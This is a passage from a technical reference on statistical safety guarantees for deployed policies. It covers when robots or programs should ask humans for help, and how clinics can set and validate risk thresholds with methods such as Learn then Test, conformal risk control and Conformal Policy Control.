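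The program also needs an accurate measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has one. The distance between two patients with the same chart is zero, so the program won't ask about the second, even if an unrecorded sign would lead the mentor to treat them differently. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the program observes everything relevant.

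*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier practical method that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulations, it needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. In the paper's example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so the state is irreversible only for the robot, but asking for help after a fatal dose would be too late.

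### A budget of human interventions

Robotics researchers often start from the amount of human time available rather than a limit on risk. In *interactive imitation learning*, a robot learns from a person's actions in situations that arise while the robot is working. Some methods let the person decide when to step in, so the person has to watch the robot constantly. In others, the robot uses a gate to determine when to request help.

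The gate in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two measures. *Novelty* is how much policies trained on different samples of the person's actions disagree about what to do. *Risk* is one minus an estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success discounted. Risk is meant to catch familiar but delicate moments, such as placing a ring over a peg.

The deployer sets a budget $\alpha_h$, the desired share of time steps in which the robot asks for help. The program sets each threshold at the $(1-\alpha_h)$-quantile of the values for states the robot has already visited. For example, if the robot has visited 10,000 states and the budget is 1%, about 100 states exceed the novelty threshold and about 100 exceed the risk threshold. If the two groups don't overlap, the robot would ask for help in about 2% of the visited states. In a simulated ring-and-peg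 task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a switch to the person in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe each rate as approximately within the budget, but the two add up to nearly twice the budget.

The robot takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. This makes interventions longer but less frequent. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 1.46 and 13.2 for an earlier method, LazyDAgger. The paper's measure of burden adds a delay for every switch, so ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less only if that delay exceeds about 52 time steps. Its trained robot, however, succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes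 to 49.

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the same task. They played a memory game between the robots' requests for help when using the three robot-gated methods, but with HG-DAgger they watched the robots continuously and decided when to intervene. Each method ran for 350 time steps.

| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Pairs found in the game | Mean robot idle time, in steps |
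|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than robots using the next best methods, and its users found 58% more pairs than LazyDAgger's users. These differences are large, but they come from ten people and one simulated task.

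A budget for help requests doesn't limit harm, however. If 5% of the states a robot meets are dangerous, a gate with a 1% risk quantile will miss most of them even if it ranks every state correctly. If none are dangerous, the robot will still ask for help in the highest-ranked 1%. The ranking can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the method depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

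### Gates that adapt as the robot improves

A fixed uncertainty threshold can keep triggering requests for help after the robot has mastered a situation. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead train a network to predict when a person would intervene. The network learns to score the person's own action −1 and a robot action +1 if it differs from the person's by more than a set tolerance. The robot asks for help when the score is high. As it learns to match the person, fewer of its actions score high, so it asks less often.

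In one simulated drive, the car in front turned suddenly and the person intervened, but the uncertainty measure gave no warning. On a later curve that the robot could handle, the same measure triggered an unnecessary request for help. The measure used only disagreement among policies, so this example doesn't test ThriftyDAgger's separate risk estimate. Cai and colleagues compared their method directly with ThriftyDAgger and report a 40% improvement in human takeover cost and learning efficiency. Their method still needs a person to watch the first few runs and intervene, because the network learns from those interventions.

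Another approach adjusts the threshold according to what the person does after taking over. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowers the threshold when the person immediately reverses the robot's last movement, a sign that the request came too late. It raises the threshold when the person does much the same as the robot would have done, because the request probably came too early. With the same number of expert actions for training, the method had higher success rates than the alternatives in most of the paper's tests.

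These methods aim to collect useful demonstrations, and the best time to ask for one may be later than the safest time. If a person takes over early, the training data fills with actions the robot already performs well. Learning from late requests also assumes that the person can reverse the error. In a hospital, several patients might be injured before a gate trained this way became strict enough.

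### Is the mentor safe, and available in time?

Every guarantee in this section depends on the quality of the mentor. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, the mentor has a 63% chance of causing at least one, and a program with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that lacks one. Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events doesn't cover events the mentor causes.

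The physicians and software testers in the earlier studies missed some unsafe recommendations and commands even when asked about them directly. A gate that refers unfamiliar cases to a person may make unsafe choices harder to spot, because those cases may be new to the person too. The mentor in the mathematical model, by contrast, has an answer for every case, including situations that only the program's own mistakes could have created.

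The choice of tasks in an experiment can hide this problem. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) tests failure detection and learning from corrections on four simulated tasks where failures are frequent but the expert policy consistently recovers from them. This is reasonable for studying how a robot learns from corrections, but it doesn't show what happens when the expert can't rescue the robot. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies software agents that use websites, addresses part of the problem with a gate that estimates from past outcomes whether the teacher can solve the current failure. Another option is to rely less on the correction itself. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the robot can learn that something went wrong even if the person's action was far from ideal.

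Timing matters as much as the quality of the answer. In both theories, the mentor answers before anything irreversible happens. In the user study, robots could stand idle while they waited, which a car in traffic can't do. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in city navigation, bases its main figures on instantaneous takeovers. Its program makes five decisions per second, so if a person needed two seconds to take control, the program would make ten more decisions first.

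Even a mentor who is rarely absent can leave many questions unanswered. If a program asks for help in 10% of a million rounds and the mentor is unavailable for 1% of those requests, the program faces 1,000 unfamiliar cases alone. The deployer needs a fallback that is safe without the mentor, such as stopping the robot. Waiting is not always a safe fallback, because delaying treatment for a patient with sepsis can be fatal.

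## How a deployer can choose and check a threshold

A clinic can use a log to estimate how likely a new treatment is to be worse than the usual one. Before setting a threshold, it also has to judge how much a mistake matters, which can't be determined from the log. It then needs to check the result on patients whose records were not used in training.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right deviation from the usual treatment gains one unit of value and a wrong one loses $c$ units. If the posterior probability that the deviation is wrong is $p$, its expected gain is $(1-p) - cp$. This is positive when

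$$p < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

A threshold of 0.05 suits a clinic where a wrong deviation does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.01 suits a ratio of 99. The threshold should be higher if the fallback is a physician whose time has a cost. If each consultation has a cost equal to half the benefit of a right deviation, the 0.05 threshold rises to 0.075.

The formula assumes that all gains are the same size and all losses are the same size. In the earlier example of a treatment that passes ESRL's test at 0.05 but does harm on average, the possible loss is 50 times the possible gain, which calls for a threshold of about 0.02. A clinic that uses one threshold everywhere assumes the same ratio of loss to gain everywhere, but that ratio probably varies if only some treatments have fatal side effects. If the program has a posterior distribution for the size of the gain, it can calculate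 the expected gain directly and give extra weight to losses if the clinic wants.

With a bell-shaped posterior, the same threshold is much stricter than the formula implies. If a deviation barely passes at 0.05, most of the losses it could cause are small, while the likely gains are larger. The last column of the table shows how heavily a clinic would have to weigh a unit of loss relative to a unit of gain for the threshold to be right.

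*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Threshold | Loss ratio $c$ if sizes are fixed | Weight on losses if the posterior is bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 690 |

A clinic that gives one unit of loss the same weight as 19 units of gain should set its threshold at about 0.13 in the bell-shaped case. If it uses 0.05 or 0.01 out of habit, it could refuse many changes that are acceptable under its own weighting.

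### Trying many settings on the same patients

A clinic can try several settings on held-out patients and keep one that looks safe, instead of deriving a threshold from costs. Suppose it tries 20 settings that are all unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing validation. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Neighbouring settings of the same gate usually produce similar policies, so they tend to pass or fail together. The real chance would therefore be lower than 64%, but it can still be well above 5%.

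Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the true risk. Choosing a rare treatment because two patients happened to recover is the same error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a set of hypothesis tests. In their notation, α is the highest acceptable risk, such as a 5% rate of serious harm, and δ is the permitted probability of approving a setting that exceeds it. The method works as follows:

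1. The deployer chooses α, δ and a list of settings.
2. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true risk is above α.
3. The program runs every setting on held-out calibration cases and calculates a *p-value* for each. If the risk really is above α, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower, and likewise for any other number.
4. A correction for multiple tests keeps the probability of even one wrong approval at or below δ.
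5. The deployer picks any approved setting.

In the last step, the deployer can reuse the same calibration data, for example to find the approved setting that performs best. This is safe because, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting on the approved list meets the limit. If the list is empty, the deployer keeps the fallback.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of settings tested. Suppose the limit is 5% harm, δ is 0.05, and there are 200 calibration patients. A setting tested alone passes with up to four harmed patients. If 20 settings are tested, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so it passes with at most two harmed patients. A setting with a true harm rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time if tested alone and about 68% of the time after the correction.

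*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this problem if the deployer can guess in advance which settings are safest. The deployer tests them in that order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. No unsafe setting can be approved unless the first unsafe one passes its test, so the probability of a wrong approval is at most δ. For ESRL, a clinic could test thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in turn. If 0.01 failed by chance, the clinic would have to stop there, even if 0.05 was also safe. The order must not depend on the calibration data. When there is no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning one from a separate part of the data.

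*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds however good or bad the original model is. But δ isn't the probability that an approved policy is unsafe. Suppose clinics test 100 policies, 90 just over the limit and ten safe. If 5% of the unsafe policies and 80% of the safe ones pass, the clinics approve 4.5 unsafe policies and eight safe ones on average, so 36% of the approved policies are unsafe. A clinic therefore can't put a p-value into the cost formula, which needs a posterior probability.

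The method also requires knowing how each setting would have done on each calibration case. That is possible for diagnoses, where the clinic eventually learns the right answer. With a treatment log, the program must use importance sampling, as high-confidence policy improvement does. A few patients with large weights can dominate the result.

### A limit on average risk

*Conformal risk control* is less strict about the calibration data. As Prinster and colleagues describe it, the program chooses the least cautious setting for which

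$$\frac{\ell_1 + \cdots + \ell_n + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\ell_1,\ldots,\ell_n$ are the losses on the calibration cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The extra $B$ stands for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet. "Conformal" methods rely on the next case being *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

With 200 patients, a limit of 5% and a loss of 1 for each harmed patient, a setting passes conformal risk control with up to nine harms, while a single setting tested with Learn then Test passes with up to four. Conformal risk control allows more harms because it keeps the risk within the limit only on average over all the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. A procedure that produced a 2% risk for nine tenths of samples and a 32% risk for the rest would meet an average limit of 5%. Learn then Test at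 δ = 0.05 would not allow this, because one sample in ten would lead to a risk above the limit and it permits at most one in 20.

The standard method also assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss for any individual case. Treatment gates can violate this assumption, because a stricter gate makes a patient worse off if the usual drug harms them and the new drug would have helped. Prinster and colleagues therefore extend the method to losses that can rise as well as fall. Their version starts at the safest setting and moves towards less cautious ones, stopping before the first setting that exceeds the limit. Its guarantee is weaker by an extra term, which grows with how fast the loss can change between settings and how much the chosen setting depends on a single calibration case.

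### Capping how far a new policy can depart

Conformal Policy Control applies this search to a policy's probabilities. It starts from a *safe policy* $\pi_0$ that already meets the risk limit, and works as follows:

1. The deployer declares a limit α on the average loss.
2. The safe policy produces a log, which the deployer splits into training and calibration data.
3. Any learning method can use the training data to produce a new policy $\pi_t$, which may be unsafe.
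4. The program caps the *likelihood ratio*, the new policy's probability for an action divided by the safe policy's, at a number β:

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

5. It reweights the calibration records to estimate the risk of the capped policy. A record gets a high weight if the capped policy would choose its action more often than the safe policy did. As before, the program adds a future case with the worst possible loss.
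6. It starts with a very low β, at which the capped policy is practically the safe one, and raises β for as long as the weighted risk stays at or below α.

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To run the capped policy, the program can draw actions from the new policy until it accepts one, accepting each with a probability of 1 or $\beta\pi_0/\pi_t$, whichever is smaller. Changing α requires a new calibration but no retraining.

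Suppose a clinic gives the usual drug to 90% of patients and an alternative to 10%. The alternative cures more people but causes a serious reaction in 12%, compared with 2% for the usual drug. The clinic's current reaction rate is 3%. A new policy that gives the alternative to 90% of patients would raise the rate to 11%. If the clinic allows a reaction rate of 5% and knows the true rates for both drugs, it can give the alternative to up to 30% of patients, which corresponds to a β of about 0.43.

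In practice the deployer has to estimate the rates. Suppose the calibration log has 1,000 patients, with 18 reactions among the 900 who took the usual drug. The table shows how the result depends on the number of reactions among the 100 who took the alternative.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Reactions to the alternative in the log | Highest permitted β | Patients who get the alternative | True reaction rate |
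|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.76 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 12 | 0.38 | 27% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 20% | 4.0% |

The policy stays within the limit if the log contains the expected 12 reactions, but exceeds it if the log happens to contain only eight. In the second case, the clinic can't tell from the log alone that the policy exceeds the limit.

If the safe policy never chooses an action, its cap is zero at every β, so the capped policy never chooses it either. This avoids the problem in ESRL's theorem, where the policy can choose a treatment that has no records. But the cap also restricts useful new actions as tightly as harmful ones, because β applies to every action.

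### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.6 bounds the average loss of the deployed policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon^{(1)}.$$

The *stability term* $\epsilon^{(1)}$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. With a limit of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, an average change of 1% gives a bound of 5.95%, and a change of 10% gives 14.5%. The bound therefore equals the declared limit only if replacing a single record does not change β. A clinic can expect β to be less stable when the new policy favours actions that are rare in the log, because a few records then have large weights.

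Prinster and colleagues chose the likelihood ratio as the control partly because of this term. If β changes by some factor, no action's probability under the capped policy can change by more than that factor. This is a mathematical property of the cap, so it holds regardless of how patients respond to treatment, but it doesn't ensure that the calibration is stable.

The theorem has other conditions that matter to a deployer:

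- **The safe policy must already meet the limit.** A clinic whose usual care causes serious reactions in 3% of patients can't use the method to reach 2%. It can see whether the weighted risk is within the limit at the lowest β, but a small log may give a misleading answer.
- **The mix of cases must stay the same.** If the clinic begins to admit sicker patients, the old records no longer represent the new ones, and Prinster and colleagues say that it may need to recalibrate.
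- **The limit applies to the average.** One group of patients could have a risk of 20% if others have a much lower one.
- **The program must know both policies' probabilities.** It can calculate them for software. For a group of clinicians it can only estimate them from the chart, and the estimates will be wrong if clinicians respond to signs that the chart doesn't record.

The required stable mix of cases is hard to maintain over a long course of treatment, because today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. A clinic could treat the whole stay as one action, but the probability ratios for the individual treatments then multiply. A policy that is 1.5 times as likely as the clinicians to choose each of ten treatments is about 58 times as likely to choose the whole sequence.

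The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of learning, the records come from several policies, each trained on earlier results, so exact weights would require a calculation over every possible order of the records, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also use a sample to estimate the largest weight a future case could have, and the sample may miss the worst case. The evidence that these shortcuts are harmless is experimental.

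### The experiments

The medical question-answering experiment tests the extended form of conformal risk control, without the cap on a policy. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered questions from a collection of about 4,850, and another model had split the answers into single claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter if it removes true claims faster than false ones.

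Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. The average share stayed at or below every limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more, partly because its guarantee is weaker. The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so it controls the errors that this model detected.

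The other two main experiments do use the cap. In one, a program chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. It started with 48 records and added ten, one at a time, with "infeasible" choices capped at 20%. Prinster and colleagues had designed the test so that the infeasible records were the unusual ones, which a program looking for new information would tend to choose. The method kept infeasible choices at the cap while prediction errors fell, in some cases to lower levels than without the cap.

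In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that resembles protein design, and it improved over 20 rounds of training. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

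A limit of 60% makes sense when a failure only wastes a simulated trial, but a hospital would need a limit of a few percent or less. The method adds a worst-case loss for the next case, which takes up a much larger share of a small limit. If all weights are equal and the limit is 1%, the calibration log needs at least 99 records before any β can pass, even if nobody in the log was harmed.

Another experiment supports declaring a risk limit directly. Prinster and colleagues compared their method with an established optimiser at three settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the optimiser explores. With a risk limit of 40%, their method stayed well below the limit at all three temperatures, while the optimiser exceeded it each time. A user of the optimiser would have had to keep searching for a temperature that met the limit, if one existed.

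### Limiting harm to individuals

A limit on average loss counts every bad outcome, including those that would have happened anyway. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit only the harm that the treatment causes. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. The guarantee is

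$$\Pr\big(Y(1) < Y(0) \text{ and the person receives the treatment}\big) \le \alpha.$$

If a program makes decisions for 1,000 people at α = 0.025, the expected number harmed by the treatment is at most 25. ESRL's α, by contrast, limits the probability of error in each state separately and concerns average outcomes.

Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. Jin and Egami therefore count *possible* harms in a randomised trial. A treated person with a bad outcome might have done well without treatment, and an untreated person with a good outcome might have done badly with it. For each new person, the program tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them:

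1. It uses separate training data to build a score that ranks people by how promising and safe the treatment looks for them.
2. It selects calibration records from the trial.
3. It counts the possible harms among people who rank at least as high as the new person.
4. It adds 1 to this count and divides by the number of calibration records plus 1. The result is the p-value.
5. It recommends the treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

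With 399 calibration records and α = 0.025, the new person gets the treatment if at most nine possible harms rank as high as that person. The proof compares the p-value from this count with an ideal one based on true harms. If the treatment would harm the new person, the actual p-value is at least as large as the ideal one, which is at or below α with probability at most α.

The selection in step 2 matters because counting every possible harm would make the rule very cautious. Suppose 90% of a certain kind of patient recover with the treatment and 60% without it. The treatment can harm at most 10% of them, because every harmed patient is among the 10% who don't recover when treated. Records of treated patients give this bound, while records of untreated patients give a looser bound of 60%. For each kind of patient, the program estimates which group gives the tighter bound. A poor estimate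 makes the rule more cautious, but the guarantee still holds.

For a finite number of records, the guarantee requires that outcomes have only two values, that treatment probabilities are known and depend only on recorded features, and that new people come from the same population as the trial. It doesn't require a correct model of outcomes. With an ordinary hospital log, the program has to estimate the treatment probabilities, and Jin and Egami prove only that the harm rate approaches the limit as the log grows. This proof also assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the model of either treatment choices or outcomes is accurate.

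The guarantee limits the probability of harm across everyone, including people who don't get the treatment. With α = 0.025, a rule that treats only 10% of people could harm a quarter of those it treats and still meet the limit. A rule that treats a random 2.5% of people would meet it even if the treatment harmed all of them. A clinic should therefore check how many people a rule treats as well as whether it meets the limit.

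In simulations with a 10% limit, both main versions of the method stayed close to the limit, while three alternatives went well over it. Jin and Egami generated the outcomes so that harm was as common as the observable data allowed, which made the test severe for an alternative that assumes such harm is rarer.

They also applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. The results below use a limit of 2.5% and cover 667 people whose data were not used for training or calibration.

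| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm (standard error) | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% (1.1) | 27.4% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% |
| Conformal Policy Learning, for best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% (0.9) | 25.4% |
| Conformal Policy Learning, for most people treated | 615 | 2.1% (0.9) | 25.0% |

The method produced a rule that treats about nine in ten people and keeps most of the benefit, but the standard errors are too large to confirm from this test alone that the harm rate is below 2.5%. Compared with treating everyone, the third rule avoids about ten possible harms but results in about 13 fewer good outcomes, net of the harms avoided. A deployer should prefer it only if causing a bad outcome is considerably worse than failing to prevent one, which is the judgement $c$ represents in the cost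 formula.

The next table compares the three approaches.

| | Learn then Test | Conformal Policy Control | Conformal Policy Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Any measurable risk | Average loss, whatever its cause | Harm caused by the treatment |
| How firmly it holds | For at least $1-\delta$ of calibration samples | On average, plus a stability term | On average |
| Data it needs | Held-out cases with a known loss for every setting | Records from a policy that already meets the limit | A randomised trial with yes-or-no outcomes |
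| If nothing passes | No certified setting | The safe policy | No treatment |

The choice between limiting all harm and limiting only harm caused by the treatment can determine whether a method is usable. If a disease kills 10% of patients under usual care, a clinic that uses usual care as its safe policy can't set a 5% limit on deaths in Conformal Policy Control, because the safe policy already exceeds that limit. The clinic could still use Conformal Policy Learning to ensure that at most 1% of patients die from a new treatment when they would otherwise have survived.

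### Who sets the limit, and when to revise it

Prinster and colleagues want users to declare the outcome they will accept, such as a harm rate, and leave technical settings like β to the program. People without statistical training can then set the limit. In a hospital, these could be the clinicians responsible for patients' safety and patients who bear the risk. A statistician can translate their decision into a threshold. The clinicians and patients should write the limit down before anyone sees the calibration results. Otherwise, developers could raise it until their policy passes, and the policy's performance would determine how much harm the hospital accepts.

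Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act regulate human oversight of high-risk systems but set no numerical threshold. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

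A clinic has to revisit its threshold when the potential harms change, for example when an antidote makes a side effect less dangerous. It has to recalibrate when the policy, the patients or the fallback changes. If overworked physicians begin to miss more unsafe recommendations, a gate that relies on them becomes less safe even though its threshold stays the same.

Monitoring can reveal some of these changes, but slowly. Suppose a clinic treats 200 patients a month, has a usual harm rate of 3%, and raises an alarm at 11 or more harms in a month. It would have a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the clinic would have about a two-thirds chance of noticing in the first month.

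Each new calibration is also another chance to approve an unsafe policy. If a clinic tests an unsafe policy every month on new patients, with a 5% chance of approval each time, the chance of at least one approval in a year is 46%. Dividing δ by 12 brings this down to about 5%, but each test then needs more patients. Reusing the same patients is worse, because developers who have seen the earlier results may adjust the policy to suit those patients.
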